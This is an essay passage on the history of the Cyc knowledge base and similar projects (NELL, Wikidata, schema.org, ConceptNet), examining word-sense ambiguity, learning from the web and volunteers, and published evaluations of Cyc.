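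Most of the rules are still short, and programs build complicated behaviour by using earlier rules to define new ones. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) uses Popper to teach tasks to a robot. Learning a whole task at once would have made the search unmanageable, so the researchers divided it into an ordered list of smaller concepts. After Popper learns one, the system adds it to the background knowledge for the next. *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* (2025), on learning rules with neural networks, gives a similar example in which the program invents a predicate for "two more than" and uses it to define "even".

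This is a small version of Lenat's pump, because each thing the program learns makes the next one easier to learn. It works on tasks with a small vocabulary and clear examples. To learn common sense this way, a system would need examples that cover most of everyday life and use predicates consistently.

### When a predicate has two meanings

Inconsistent predicates affect learning differently from deduction. Suppose Eve's parents are Frank and Cara. One person enters `parent(Frank, Eve)`, and another, who thinks the child comes first, enters `parent(Eve, Cara)`. The correct rule about grandparents now wrongly implies that Frank is Cara's grandparent. If a tenth of the `parent` facts are reversed, only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of real grandparent relationships still have both the facts needed to derive them.

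Trained people make this mistake too. Cycorp defined `primarySupervisor` with the supervisor as the second argument. Under that definition, one of the rules learned from Cyc means that if your boss takes part in a project you manage, it is probably your main project. But when Cycorp's researchers explained the rule in English, they said that the manager supervises the participant. Both versions sound reasonable, so a reviewer could easily approve the rule without noticing the difference.

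Different senses of a word cause a similar problem. Suppose a rule about inherited traits is always true of parents by birth, but true of adoptive parents half the time, by coincidence. If 90% of the parents in the data are parents by birth, the rule scores 95%, and the program will probably keep it. It will then be wrong about half of all adoptive parents. If the two kinds are equally common, the rule scores 75%. A program that requires 80% would discard it, even though it is always true in one sense of "parent".

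A learning program can separate two senses of a word without anyone noticing that the word is ambiguous, which hand-written axioms cannot do. If the data also records who was adopted, the program can find that adding the condition "x did not adopt y" raises the score to 100%. A program that invents predicates could then give the narrower sense its own term.

But this takes enough examples of each sense. Cabral and colleagues warn that splitting a predicate leaves each part with fewer facts, so a program may learn rules that fit only a few cases, or miss a good rule for lack of evidence. For example, a program that requires at least 10 examples can learn a rule about a predicate with 12, but if somebody splits those into 7 and 5, it can't learn a rule about either part.

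## 1994 to 2013: reading text and asking the public

Learning rules by induction takes many facts, and Lenat had expected Cyc to get most of them by reading. But reading requires some of the knowledge it is supposed to provide. To understand a sentence, a program must choose a sense for each word, and choosing the right one often depends on knowing something about the world.

Panton and colleagues give the example "The bank is closed on Sundays", which a program may misread unless it knows that riverbanks don't have opening hours. They also compare "The police arrested the protestors because they feared violence" with a version that ends "because they advocated violence". The grammar is the same, but "they" means the police in the first sentence and the protestors in the second.

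### The box in the pen

Lenat's example of the box and the pen goes back to Bar-Hillel, the logician who criticised McCarthy's airport example in 1958. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) tells a four-sentence story in which a boy called John looks for his toy box. He finds it, the box is in the pen, and he is very happy. A translator has to know whether the pen is a playpen or a writing pen, because other languages are very unlikely to use one word for both.

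Some researchers hoped that the surrounding words would settle such questions. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start machine translation, had proposed looking at N words on either side of the ambiguous one, with N as large as necessary. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for human readers because they know roughly how big toy boxes and pens are. John's story doesn't give their sizes, so a machine could process all of it and still be unable to determine which kind of pen was meant. Nearby words can also mislead. "Inkstand" suggests a writing pen, which is right for "The pen was in the inkstand" but wrong for "The inkstand was in the pen".

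When Bar-Hillel put this to colleagues, they usually asked why nobody could give the machine the missing knowledge. He called that idea "utterly chimerical", because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia and people know infinitely many facts. Anyone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. He accepted that a machine might infer such facts instead of storing them, but he knew of no serious proposal for making it do so when a person would.

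Cyc was a serious proposal of this kind. Its inference engine could handle the chairs, and a few rules about sizes would handle the toy box. Bar-Hillel was also wrong that no imaginable program could pick the right sense of "pen", since language models now do it routinely. But his warning about partial success was a good one. He estimated that the methods of 1960 left at least five or six words ambiguous in a 20-word Russian sentence. A program that cuts the possible translations from tens of thousands to about 80 seems nearly finished, but he expected the rest to take many times the effort already spent. He recommended keeping a human editor.

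Learning from text is possible despite the circle, because children get started somehow. Cyc's founders planned to break the circle by writing enough knowledge by hand for Cyc to start reading. They also thought some knowledge would have to come from people anyway. Panton and colleagues give the example "Once people die, they stay dead", which no textbook or almanac is likely to mention.

### From English to CycL

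Cycorp's programs could read English at several depths. The simplest method matched words and phrases to formal terms through the lexicon. Another used templates with a blank, such as "X was founded in ___". The most ambitious tried to turn a whole sentence into a formula. For a sentence like "Fred ate a croissant", it would go roughly like this:

1. A parser works out the grammar. "Fred" is the subject, "ate" is the verb and "a croissant" is the object. Cycorp adapted two parsers from outside researchers for this, one of them statistical.
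2. The lexicon supplies a pattern for "eat" with an object: there is an eating event, the subject performs it, and the object is what the subject eats.
3. The program fills in the pattern:

`(#$and (#$isa ?E #$EatingEvent) (#$performedBy ?E #$Fred) (#$consumedObject ?E ?C) (#$isa ?C #$Croissant))`

4. Cyc compares the result with its knowledge base and rejects readings that contradict it.

Common sense was supposed to help most in the last step, and it works well when the wrong sense of a word refers to the wrong kind of thing. In one of Panton and colleagues' examples, a program looking for Lenat's occupation finds the phrase "Lenat is a prime example" and could infer that his occupation is "prime number". Cyc rejects this because, according to its knowledge base, prime numbers are not occupations.

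Bar-Hillel's sentence is harder. Playpens and writing pens are both physical objects, so a rule that things are located in physical objects allows either meaning. Cyc would need to compare sizes and find the relevant rules quickly enough to do this for every ambiguous word in a text.

In 1994 the project claimed that Cyc could handle the syntax of about 75% of the sentences in the newspaper *USA Today*. If the failures were independent, Cyc would handle every sentence in a five-sentence paragraph only about 24% of the time. The figure also has little bearing on the circle, because "The box was in the pen" has the same grammar whether "pen" means a writing tool or an enclosure.

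### Filling in blanks from the web

By 2005 Cycorp thought that the knowledge base was large enough to try learning from the web. Matuszek, Witbrock and colleagues, in *Searching for Common Sense*, avoided most of the difficulty of reading by looking only for simple facts in predictable phrases. Their program worked in six steps:

1. It chose a question with one blank, such as when the African National Congress was founded.
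2. It turned the question into search phrases and sent them to Google.
3. It looked in the results for words next to the phrase that could fill the blank, and translated them into CycL.
4. It checked whether Cyc could already prove or disprove the new fact.
5. It turned the fact back into English and searched for that, to catch misreadings. In one case the program had concluded from a page about machine translation that Lenat had been a paramedic, and this second search found nothing to support it.
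6. A person reviewed whatever was left.

The researchers picked the 134 relations for the trial by hand and wrote 233 search templates for them. The program chose the subjects itself, starting with those that Cyc knew most about. When the subjects were people, they tended to be Cycorp's own ontologists.

The trial produced 1,016 candidate facts (the published figures leave one unaccounted for):

| Result | Candidates |
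|---|---|
| Cyc already knew it | 384 |
| Cyc's knowledge contradicted it | 4 |
| The second Google search found no support | 566 |
| New and supported | 61 |

A reviewer judged 32 of the 61 (52%) correct. A year later, Panton and colleagues reported that about half of the sentences from initial trials were correct, which probably refers to the same result.

Cyc's knowledge had already helped in the third step by limiting what could fill each blank. But when the program checked complete candidates against 20 years of hand-written common sense, it rejected only four, including the claim that Iran is north of itself. The claim that the Ku Klux Klan was located in the actress Gillian Anderson passed this check and was rejected only at the second Google search.

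Matuszek and colleagues say that the second search correctly kept 80% of the new, true facts. They counted all 32 true facts that it kept, but only the eight in a sample of 53 that it rejected. If the sample was typical, about 85 of the 566 rejected facts were true, so the search kept only about 27% of the true facts. Missing so many might not matter much on the web, where there is always another page to search, but it would make the program much worse at finding facts than the published figure suggests.

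The program collected simple facts but no "if … then" rules. Matuszek and colleagues thought this was appropriate, because experts shouldn't have to spend their time on facts such as founding dates. They also acknowledged that Cyc's original promise, to have enough knowledge to learn from language as people do, "has not yet been fulfilled."

### Two National Liberation Armies

Shah, Schneider and colleagues reported a larger trial in *Automated Population of Cyc* in 2006. A similar program looked for facts about 413 terrorist groups, such as their founders, members and locations, and found at least one fact for 162 of them. Of 1,045 candidate facts, 324 passed the automatic checks, and human reviewers accepted 156 of those, or 48%. The reviewers checked only whether each fact was a reasonable reading of its web page, so some of the 156 may have been false.

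The reviewers accepted 57% of the founding dates as correct, but only 10% of the locations. One web page described Concord as a suburb "located in Ku Klux Klan country", and the program interpreted this to mean that something was located in the Klan itself.

The trial also gives a rare measurement of how much harm ambiguity did. Five groups had names that were very common or shared with another group. For example, the program confused Bolivia's National Liberation Army with Colombia's. These five groups accounted for 51 of the 168 errors, or 30%. Without those errors, accuracy would have been 57% instead of 48%. Most of the errors had other causes, such as splitting a person's name in two.

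This ambiguity was in a name, which is easier to deal with than ambiguity in a word like "person". Everyone agrees that two armies share the name, and Shah and colleagues suggested adding a place name to the search to tell them apart. Cyc's knowledge also prevented some mistakes. The program found the sentence "Switzerland is north of Germany" in a true-or-false quiz, and Cyc rejected it because it had already recorded that Switzerland is south of Germany.

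### Asking the public

People who know nothing about logic still know that cafés sell coffee, so Cycorp also tried to collect knowledge from volunteers. The easiest way was to have them fill in forms. One form-based tool, the Factivore, asked for details in English and turned the answers into CycL. Lightly trained experts, some of them volunteers, used it to enter half a million assertions about terrorist attacks at 96 an hour. At that rate the work takes about 2.6 person-years, whereas half a million rules would take more than 330 at the team's estimate of 80 minutes each. This difference may help explain how Cyc could grow so much faster than that estimate allows. Witbrock and colleagues mention tens of thousands of useful assertions from the volunteer effort, and also many incorrect ones.

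Rules were much harder to collect. Cycorp built tools for untrained people to write them, but these people were usually even slower than ontologists and seldom wrote useful complex rules. Even "Croissants contain flour" caused trouble, because people confused croissants in general with a particular croissant.

Letting users choose from a list was easier. Another tool scanned web pages about cafés for nouns that might be things cafés sell, and the user ticked the correct ones. Reviewers got through 609 suggestions an hour and accepted 414. The accepted suggestions are general rules, since they apply to all cafés, but they all have the same simple form, and an ontologist had to choose the relation in advance. Users enjoyed this task, but people who had to type in the typical sizes of objects found that dull.

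Volunteers could also judge sentences that Cyc had guessed by running its rules backwards. Reviewers judged about four a minute if they could skip the ones they didn't know, and one a minute if they had to look up the answer. Some of the guesses were entertainingly strange, such as that Osama bin Laden was a triangle.

Shah and colleagues mention that Cycorp was turning this kind of checking into a game. Players would confirm or reject simple facts, and a fact would gain extra support once enough of them agreed independently. Cycorp's public game was called FACTory. Agreement protects well against careless players. If each is wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, three players will all be wrong about the same fact less than 1% of the time.

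It gives less protection against ambiguity, because everyone may read a word in the same unintended sense. Panton and colleagues explain that Cyc could translate its assertions into either short English sentences that might be ambiguous or precise ones that could be long and stilted. Suppose a game asks whether all people are omnivores, as Cyc's entry for `#$Person` implies. Most players will think of vegetarians and answer no, which is correct for the English sentence but wrong for the CycL assertion behind it.

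Witbrock and colleagues hoped to collect enough facts from the public to derive general rules by induction. Cycorp kept its human check, which Lenat and Marcus report still applied to every axiom in 2023.

### Wikipedia

In 2009, Sarjant, Legg and colleagues at the University of Waikato in New Zealand added 35,000 concepts from Wikipedia to ResearchCyc without human checking. In *“All You Can Eat” Ontology-Building*, they report that Cycorp's own web searches had added only 2,000 assertions, because a person had to approve each one.

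Their program first matched Cyc's terms to Wikipedia articles. To avoid confusing different senses, it accepted a match only if the article also led back to the same term. For example, Cyc's term for the director of an organisation led to the article "Film director", but that article led back to Cyc's term for film directors, so the program rejected the match. This test removed 43% of the matches.

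It then looked for new members of Cyc's categories. Wikipedia's category "Dogs" included the articles "Fear of dogs" and "Puppy Bowl", so instead of copying such categories, it mostly relied on the first sentence of an article, which often has the form "X is a Y". If that didn't work, it looked at the box of standard facts beside the article. The article on the Oriental rat flea, for instance, has the same kind of box as the articles on other fleas.

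Twenty-two volunteers evaluated a sample of the program's output. A majority judged 88% of the new concepts to be in the right category, and the volunteers were unanimous about 57%. The program did worse at deciding whether an article was about an individual or a kind of thing, where a majority agreed with it 68% of the time. Some of the disagreement may be due to the volunteers' lack of training in this distinction.

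Cyc rejected about 3% of the assertions, and the researchers who checked these rejections found that about 96% were correct. One rejected assertion was that ponies are a kind of gym horse, the apparatus that gymnasts vault over. Cyc's knowledge could therefore be used to catch an error caused by an ambiguous word, but the volunteers' verdicts suggest that Cyc missed more errors than it caught.

Sarjant and colleagues wrote that they had increased Cyc's common-sense knowledge by 30%, which is a generous description. The new concepts came with about seven assertions each, but many of these recorded the article's title, web address or first sentence. The rest mainly placed things in categories, for example by classifying a particular station as a radio station. Some were simple general rules, such as that every *Pelusios* is a turtle, but none was like the rule that people are happy when someone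 they love achieves something.

When they ran the program again on a tenth of the enlarged ontology, it found 1,661 more concepts, which suggests about 16,000 for the whole. Adding knowledge had therefore made it possible to add more, as Lenat had predicted. But his knowledge pump could keep going by itself only if each run added at least as much as the one before. The second run would have added less than half as much as the first, and if each later run shrank in the same proportion, the total would level off at around 65,000 concepts.

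### NELL

In January 2010 Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University started the Never-Ending Language Learner, or NELL, and left it running day and night. It was the most sustained attempt at a program that learns by reading, and it did not use Cyc's axioms. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes its first 67 days. NELL began with 123 categories, such as cities and scientists, and 55 relations, with 10 to 15 examples of each.

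From known cities, NELL could learn that the phrase "mayor of X" usually contains the name of a city. It used the phrase to find more cities, which helped it learn more phrases. Other parts of the program used lists on web pages or the spelling of names. NELL accepted a belief if one part gave it a very high confidence score or several parts supported it. NELL lacked common sense, but it could rely on repetition. The web states most well-known facts many times, so a program can ignore the sentences it can't interpret.

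After 67 days NELL had 242,453 beliefs, an estimated 74% of them correct. About 95% of the beliefs only assigned something to a category. Accuracy fell from 90% in the first third of the run to 71% in the second and 57% in the last, partly because the easiest facts came first and partly because NELL's mistakes led to more mistakes.

An ambiguous word caused one of these chains of errors. NELL had "cookies" on its list of baked goods. Many sentences on the web are about whether cookies are enabled in a browser, so NELL learned to treat "X are enabled in" as a phrase about baked goods. It then found "persistent cookies" in the same phrase. Another part of the program had learned that names of baked goods often end in "cookies", so it also classified persistent cookies as a baked good, and NELL added them to the list. Carlson and colleagues had designed the parts to make different mistakes so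 that one part's errors could be caught by another, but the ambiguity of "cookies" led both parts to the same mistake.

NELL stored information about words rather than the things they stand for. Krishnamurthy and Mitchell (2011), in *Which Noun Phrases Denote Which Concepts?*, tried to separate the two. If NELL had recorded "apple" as both a company and a fruit, their program created a separate sense of the word for each. It could then work out that Steve Jobs ran the company, because the relation between a chief executive and a company can't apply to a fruit. In their evaluation, 87% of the senses the program created corresponded to real concepts.

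The method assumes that a word has at most one sense in each category, so it can't distinguish two companies with the same name, or two National Liberation Armies. It also needs a category for each sense. It could distinguish "person" meaning a human being from "person" meaning a company, but not two senses that both apply to human beings.

By July 2017 NELL had about 117 million beliefs and held 3.8 million of them with high confidence. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) reports that the accuracy of NELL's most confident new predictions had improved over the years. People had helped by marking beliefs as wrong more than 85,000 times. Some errors still spread. For example, NELL came to treat phrases ending in "layer", including "cloud layer", as positions in sport.

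NELL also used a method similar to FOIL to learn general rules, such as that athletes play in the league their team plays in. In 2010 a person took only a few minutes to review the new rules and approved 92% of them. NELL eventually had hundreds of thousands of rules, each with a probability, but they could use only the relations in its vocabulary. It could propose new relations, such as which animals eat which foods, and Mitchell and colleagues report that it had added 62 after a final check by people. But NELL had no way to represent time or space, so it could not have expressed much of what Cyc's ontologists wrote down, such as that Lincoln was no longer president two months after his assassination.

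## 1985 to 2026: knowledge bases with facts and few axioms

NELL could collect millions of beliefs because nearly all of them were very simple. Several other large projects also used simpler statements than Cyc's, mostly on purpose. Some grew far larger than Cyc and attracted many more users.

### Designed ontologies

Like Cyc, EDR (Electronic Dictionary Research) had a carefully designed system of categories. A Japanese institute compiled it from 1986 to 1995 with money from the government and eight computer companies. The institute arranged about 400,000 concepts in a hierarchy and linked them to Japanese and English words. Lenat remembered a Japanese project that divided things with souls from things without, which was probably EDR. Cyc had about a quarter as many terms in 1995. EDR also recorded simple relations between concepts, such as that birds can fly, but it had hardly any "if …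 then" rules because its main purpose was machine translation.

SUMO, the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology, kept axioms. Ian Niles and Adam Pease started it in 2000 by merging several public ontologies. According to one axiom in its *Human* entry, every building has a human who lives or does something in it. A program can use this to infer that somebody has been inside a particular warehouse, even if the knowledge base has no facts about its occupants. The axiom doesn't specify a time, so it also applies to abandoned warehouses. But SUMO has only about 80,000 axioms, less than 4% of the number of assertions Cyc had in 2006.

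### Words, phrases and simple facts

The psychologist George Miller started WordNet at Princeton in 1985. It groups words that share a sense, such as "car" and "automobile", and links each group to others with broader or narrower meanings.

Open Mind Common Sense, which Marvin Minsky, Push Singh and others started at MIT in 1999, asked the public for common-sense statements in plain English. One contribution was "The last thing you do when you cook dinner is wash your dishes". Volunteers didn't need to know logic, so the project avoided the trouble Cycorp had when it asked untrained people for rules. A program then turned many of the sentences into links between phrases, such as `UsedFor(coat, keeping warm)`, and these links became the core of ConceptNet.

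Freebase and Wikidata are knowledge graphs, which consist mainly of simple facts that link two items by a relation. Most of their facts concern particular people, places and things. Metaweb opened Freebase to the public in 2007, and Google bought the company in 2010. Schema.org is a shared vocabulary that website owners use to label the facts on their own pages.

| Project | Written by | Size | Main use |
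|---|---|---|---|
| EDR, 1986–1995 | staff of a Japanese institute | about 400,000 concepts | research on machine translation |
| SUMO, since 2000 | a few ontologists | about 25,000 terms and 80,000 axioms | testing theorem provers, organising other vocabularies |
| WordNet, from 1985 | experts at Princeton | over 100,000 groups of synonyms | research on word senses |
| Open Mind Common Sense, 1999–2016 | over 15,000 volunteers | over 1 million English sentences | raw material for ConceptNet |
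| ConceptNet | programs, from volunteers' sentences and other databases | about 21 million links in 2017 | supplying common sense to language programs |
| Freebase, 2007–2016 | volunteers, imports and Google | about 1.9 billion facts | first basis of Google's Knowledge Graph |
| Wikidata, since 2012 | volunteers and their programs | 118 million items and 1.65 billion statements in 2025 | facts for Wikipedia, search and research |
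| Schema.org, since 2011 | search companies and volunteers (vocabulary), site owners (data) | over 800 categories; 45 million sites in 2024 | search results, e-mail assistants |

The Wikidata figures come from Patel-Schneider and Doğan's *Wikidata as a Challenge for Rule Systems*, and most of the other figures come from the projects themselves. These figures can't be used to rank the projects because the units differ too much. A SUMO axiom can cover every building in the world, while a Wikidata statement may give one person's date of birth.

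### What a triple can state

A triple is a fact that links two items by a relation. Cycorp compares triples to three-word sentences and gives the height of the Eiffel Tower as an example. It contrasts this with Cyc's rule that narrowing a pipe raises the pressure upstream, which takes seven arguments in CycL.

Someone can still name the pressure rule and attach each of its seven parts to that name with a triple, much as Cyc's ontologists split "John gave Mary a book" into statements about an event. The result is clumsy but keeps all the parts, so the number of arguments is not the main limitation.

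General rules with variables are a different matter. Cycorp's example about prison is that anyone released had an earlier trial, which found them guilty of a still earlier crime. In logic this is roughly

`∀x ∀r (released(x, r) ⇒ ∃t ∃c (foundGuilty(x, c, t) ∧ before(c, t) ∧ before(t, r)))`

where x is the person, r the release, t the trial and c the crime. (It is a default, since courts also release people before trial, and sometimes convict people of crimes that never happened.)

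A knowledge graph can record Fred's crime, trial and release as separate facts. If nobody knows when the trial was, some graphs let an editor enter a placeholder for the date, but someone has to do this separately for every prisoner. The rule covers all prisoners at once, including those not yet entered in the graph, so no list of triples about individuals is equivalent to it.

An editor could also store the rule as triples, one for each symbol, but only a program written to interpret them would treat them as a rule. Wikidata, for example, contains the statement that the relation "subclass of" is transitive, but nothing in Wikidata acts on it. Patel-Schneider and Doğan explain that Wikidata has no rules and no built-in inference, so anyone who wants a list of all animals has to write a query that follows the links from class to class.

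A program could add class memberships by applying two rules. The first is that "subclass of" is transitive, and the second is that a member of a class also belongs to every broader class. Together, the rules would bring the total to about 1.5 billion memberships, or about 13 for each item.

### From CycL to schema.org

R. V. Guha, who developed Cyc's theory of contexts, spent much of his later career on simpler languages. According to his web page, *Ramanathan V. Guha*, he co-led Cyc from 1987 to 1994 and was responsible for CycL. He then worked at Apple on a format for describing web content as a graph, and at Netscape on RSS, which websites use to announce new articles, and on RDF, a standard format for triples. At Google he started schema.org. Since May 2025 he has been at Microsoft, working on NLWeb, a project that lets people ask websites questions in ordinary language.

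*Evolution of Structured Data on the Web* (Guha, Brickley and Macbeth, 2015) explains the design of schema.org. Before schema.org, search engines recommended different vocabularies, and most site owners used none of them or made mistakes. Millions of people publish websites, but only a few companies build programs to read the data, so the designers left the difficult work to the companies. They believed that nobody reads long specifications and that people copy an example and edit it. They would add complexity only after people were using the simple version and asking for more.

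Events, reservations and offers can all have a start date, so Schema.org lists all three categories for that relation. In many older systems, a relation can apply to only one category, so the designers would have had to invent one that covers all three, with a name like "Temporally Commencable Activity". Schema.org's hierarchy is meant to help people browse the vocabulary, and Guha and colleagues contrast this with Cyc, where the hierarchy represents common sense. They also shared other web developers' scepticism about "premature formalism", by which they meant adding systems of logical rules too early.

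In a sample of 10 billion web pages, the share using schema.org rose from 22% to 31% in a year, and the pages that used it had an average of 26 assertions each. That comes to about 80 billion assertions, more than 2,500 times as many as Cyc had in 2023. Simplicity helped schema.org spread, but Guha and colleagues give much of the credit to the search engines that backed the vocabulary, and site owners had an obvious incentive to please Google.

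Unlike Guha, Lenat and Marcus objected to simple languages. They called the logic of knowledge graphs "baby-talk" and thought it would be a huge barrier to a trustworthy general AI. Their view is compatible with Guha's, because his reasons concern how much effort site owners will put into their data and don't imply that simple facts are enough for common sense.

### Elephants, persons and genes

These projects also took most of their terms from ordinary words. ConceptNet doesn't reliably separate the senses of a word. Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues (2021) point out in *Refined Commonsense Knowledge from Large-Scale Web Contents* that it lists a trunk as part of an elephant and also as a place for a spare tyre. A program that combines the two facts can conclude that elephants contain spare tyres.

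Nguyen and colleagues built their own collection of 2 million assertions from web pages. To separate the senses of "bus", they compared each page with the Wikipedia article on the intended sense, which helped them leave out pages about computer networks. They also kept longer phrases, such as "bus accident" and "elephant habitat", because these are rarely ambiguous. Keeping longer phrases is sensible and takes little effort, but it works less well for "person", since people who mean a legal person often write only "person".

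Wikidata gives each item its own number, so two items can share an English name. It has separate items for "human" and "person". WikiDP's *person (Q215627)*, which reproduces the Wikidata entry, describes a person as a being with the capacities or attributes of personhood and includes an instruction to use "human" for humans. Under that description, Locke's rational parrot could be a person without being human.

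The links between the items bring some of the ambiguity back. According to Wikidata's WikiProject Ontology's *WikiProject Ontology/Modelling*, "human" is a subclass of "person". WikiDP's copy lists "person" in turn under "legal person", which WikiDP's *legal person (Q3778211)* defines as any entity recognised as having privileges and obligations. The description of "human" in CityGraph's *human (Q5)*, apparently another copy from Wikidata, covers every member of the species "from embryo to adult". A program that follows the links can reason like this:

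1. A human embryo is a human.
2. Every human is a person.
3. Every person is a legal person.
4. So every human embryo is a legal person.

The same steps imply that enslaved people were legal persons even under laws that denied it. Each link is reasonable by itself, but "person" means a being with certain capacities in one link and a holder of legal rights in the other. Editors could add more items to separate these senses, but WikiProject Ontology warns that doing this for every word with several meanings would "lead to an impractical explosion of items".

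Schema.org has a single category, `Person`, for people who are "alive, dead, undead, or fictional". In a mailing-list discussion about whether the category included Chewbacca, Coyle (2014) recalled that a film archive had struggled with Tweety Bird. He was both a character and an actor, and had a creator and a trademark but no date of birth. Coyle suggested calling him a `Person` anyway.

In 2022 somebody asked on the same list how to indicate whether a person really exists. Brickley warned against drawing conclusions from a missing label, just as a missing calorie count doesn't mean that a recipe has no calories. Cyc needed two contexts to separate the vampires in Dracula from the real world, whereas schema.org leaves it to whoever uses the data to distinguish fiction from reality.

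Wikidata's editors declared about 7,000 pairs of classes to have no members in common, for example abstract entities and concrete objects. Doğan and Patel-Schneider (2024), in *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata*, found nearly 10 million cases of an item belonging to both classes in a pair. They traced the conflicts between classes to 14,480 root cases, and 10,656 of these (74%) came from the ambiguous word "gene". Editors had used it both for a sequence of bases, which is information, and for the physical molecule.

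That figure overstates how much ambiguity contributes to Wikidata's problems. All of those cases come from one mistake about "gene", and editors could clear them by no longer classing genes as abstract. Up to 3,727 other mistakes may remain, and some have nothing to do with ambiguity. For example, editors had declared that no vehicle is both a watercraft and an aircraft, but a seaplane is both.

Another common error involves the word "is". The Golden Gate Bridge is a suspension bridge, and a suspension bridge is a bridge. The first statement puts an individual in a class, and the second a class inside a broader one. English uses "is" for both, but Wikidata has separate relations, "instance of" and "subclass of", and editors mix them up. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, Zhao and Takeda (2025) found that in most subjects at least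 40% of the items they sampled misused the two relations. In subjects such as genetics, 80% or more did. Their test was strict, so many of these errors may be harmless.

Such errors can spoil even short inferences. Margaret Warren, who helped make an image search tool that followed Wikidata's class links, reported in 2021 that a search for "communication medium" could return a picture of a bay in New Zealand. Hayes, who had called in 1978 for a committee to axiomatise everyday physics, commented that poor data put even such basic inferences at risk. *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata* (2024) attributes the accumulation of errors partly to a policy of not prioritising corrections over new information.

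### Who supplies the rules

Most people who use a knowledge graph look up single facts, so these errors rarely affect them. If somebody misclassifies a gene, Richard Feynman's date of birth is still correct. This helps explain why Wikidata is widely useful despite its many contradictions, and why its editors can work together without first agreeing on how to define a person.

Knowledge graphs also show that labour need not limit the size of a knowledge base. In 2020 Wikidata received between 300 and 1,100 edits a minute. At the lower rate, its editors and their programs would make 30 million edits, as many as Cyc has assertions, in about ten weeks. Cyc had a labour problem because it needed a kind of statement that few people could write.

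Size has not produced the kind of learning that Lenat predicted. Wikidata has about 55 times as many statements as Cyc, and it still grows because people and the programs they write add to it. *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge* (Ilievski, Oltramari and colleagues, 2021) found that collections of common sense had contributed relatively little to programs' performance on reasoning tests compared with language models, although they helped more when training data was scarce. Cyc did not learn by itself either, even though it had the general rules that these knowledge bases mostly lack.

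In knowledge graphs, the rules are mostly in the programs that use the data. Guha and colleagues describe how Google can use an e-mail about a restaurant booking to remind someone when to leave. The e-mail contains schema.org labels for the restaurant and the time. It doesn't contain the facts that diners have to be at the restaurant to eat, that getting there takes time, or that heavy traffic makes the journey longer. Google's programmers knew all this and wrote the reminder program accordingly. If the diner also had to wait for a babysitter, somebody would have to write another rule.

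## 1993 to 2026: tests, uses and verdicts

Cyc's general rules were meant to spare programmers this kind of work. In 1993, Guha and Lenat replied to reviewers of their book that Cyc was an engineering effort, not an experiment to test a hypothesis. They were building a shared resource for many programs to use. Outsiders can check whether Cyc is such a resource more easily than whether it has general intelligence, by asking it unfamiliar questions and counting the programs that use it. But for most of the project's history, few outsiders could question Cyc.

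### Bread and drink

In 1994 Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, took a long list of questions to a demonstration of Cyc. A student paper by Shawn Stoffer (2000) gives some examples. One was how much taller Tom is than Harry, if Tom is three inches taller than Dick and Dick is two inches taller than Harry. Another was whether Tom could be taller than himself. Pratt barely started on the list because most of the questions were plainly beyond Cyc.

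Finney (2001) summarised Pratt's findings in a mailing-list post. Cyc's knowledge included the fact that bread was food, but not that bread wasn't a drink, or that food and drink are normally different things. It lacked any connection between hunger and starvation, although it had the facts that lack of food causes hunger and that people can die of starvation. It had facts about which planets were bigger than others, but not how big any of them were. It also lacked the fact that the sky is blue, though it had the fact that the Earth has an atmosphere.

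These gaps seem to be like the one about melted statues, where nobody had thought to write the missing axiom, and they have little to do with ambiguous words. An ontologist could have fixed the bread problem in a few minutes by adding that food and drink are separate by default, with an exception for soup. But the project had been running for ten years, and one visitor still found several such gaps in a single visit, in subjects that any small child knows about.

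Finney thought Cyc's coverage was less than a third of what Lenat's reports had led Pratt to expect, so he doubted that the threefold growth since then would have changed Pratt's impression much. According to Stoffer, Pratt concluded that he had set his expectations too high. Pratt saw only one demonstration, and Cycorp apparently never invited him back to see whether Cyc had improved.

### The Strait of Hormuz

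DARPA ran a larger test, spending $34 million over three years on its High Performance Knowledge Bases programme. It aimed to build knowledge bases of around a million axioms quickly by reusing existing ones. In June 1998 the programme tested two teams on an invented crisis in which fighting between Saudi Arabia and Iran closes the Strait of Hormuz. One team, led by the company Teknowledge, used Cyc. The other, led by the contractor SAIC, combined several smaller knowledge bases with the most general part of Cyc's vocabulary.

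A typical question was what risks Iran would face if it closed the strait. The answer key included economic sanctions and a limited military response. The organisers published about 100 sample questions in advance, with blanks that they could fill in billions of ways, so nobody could prepare an answer to each. Experts graded more than 1,500 answers for correctness, explanation, sources and how well the system had represented the question.

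On the sample questions, Teknowledge's system got full marks for correctness on nearly 80% of those it answered, and SAIC's on nearly 70%. On the first batch of new questions, both managed about 60%. After four days of repairs, both reached about 70% on the same batch. On fresh questions of a similar kind, both fell back to about 60%, although their total marks held up. After the organisers changed the scenario, Teknowledge's system moved about ten points ahead. It also answered more questions than SAIC's throughout.

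These were good results for 1998, and the Cyc team had the better system. But Cycorp and Teknowledge had added about 80,000 assertions and 8,000 concepts to Cyc for this one subject, some of them automatically. Cyc's common sense helped, but it still needed a lot of new knowledge about the subject.

Cyc did less well on another problem in the same programme, working out how an army's engineers would get round a destroyed bridge or a blocked tunnel. Two of the four systems entered used Cyc. The organisers preferred the other two, from the University of Southern California and George Mason University, and judged that both performed at an expert level. The Cyc teams did produce one good example of what general knowledge can do. Their single rule that you must have control over something to use it as a device covered bulldozers, mine ploughs and recovery vehicles, because Cyc already had a category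 for the kinds of event involved.

Hiltzik's 2001 newspaper article gave a more flattering account of what seems to be the same evaluation. It reported, based on the company's word, that Cyc had scored better than a dozen other systems combined. The published results don't show a lead anywhere near that large. Finney saw no conflict between the Pentagon test and Pratt's visit. He thought Cyc was good at combining facts that its staff had just entered about a defined subject, and that this was different from having common sense.

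In *Does prior knowledge facilitate the development of knowledge-based systems?*, Cohen, Chaudhri and colleagues studied how much prior knowledge the teams had reused in the first year. They found that some kinds helped more than others. This was a modest finding, given that the programme was founded on reuse.

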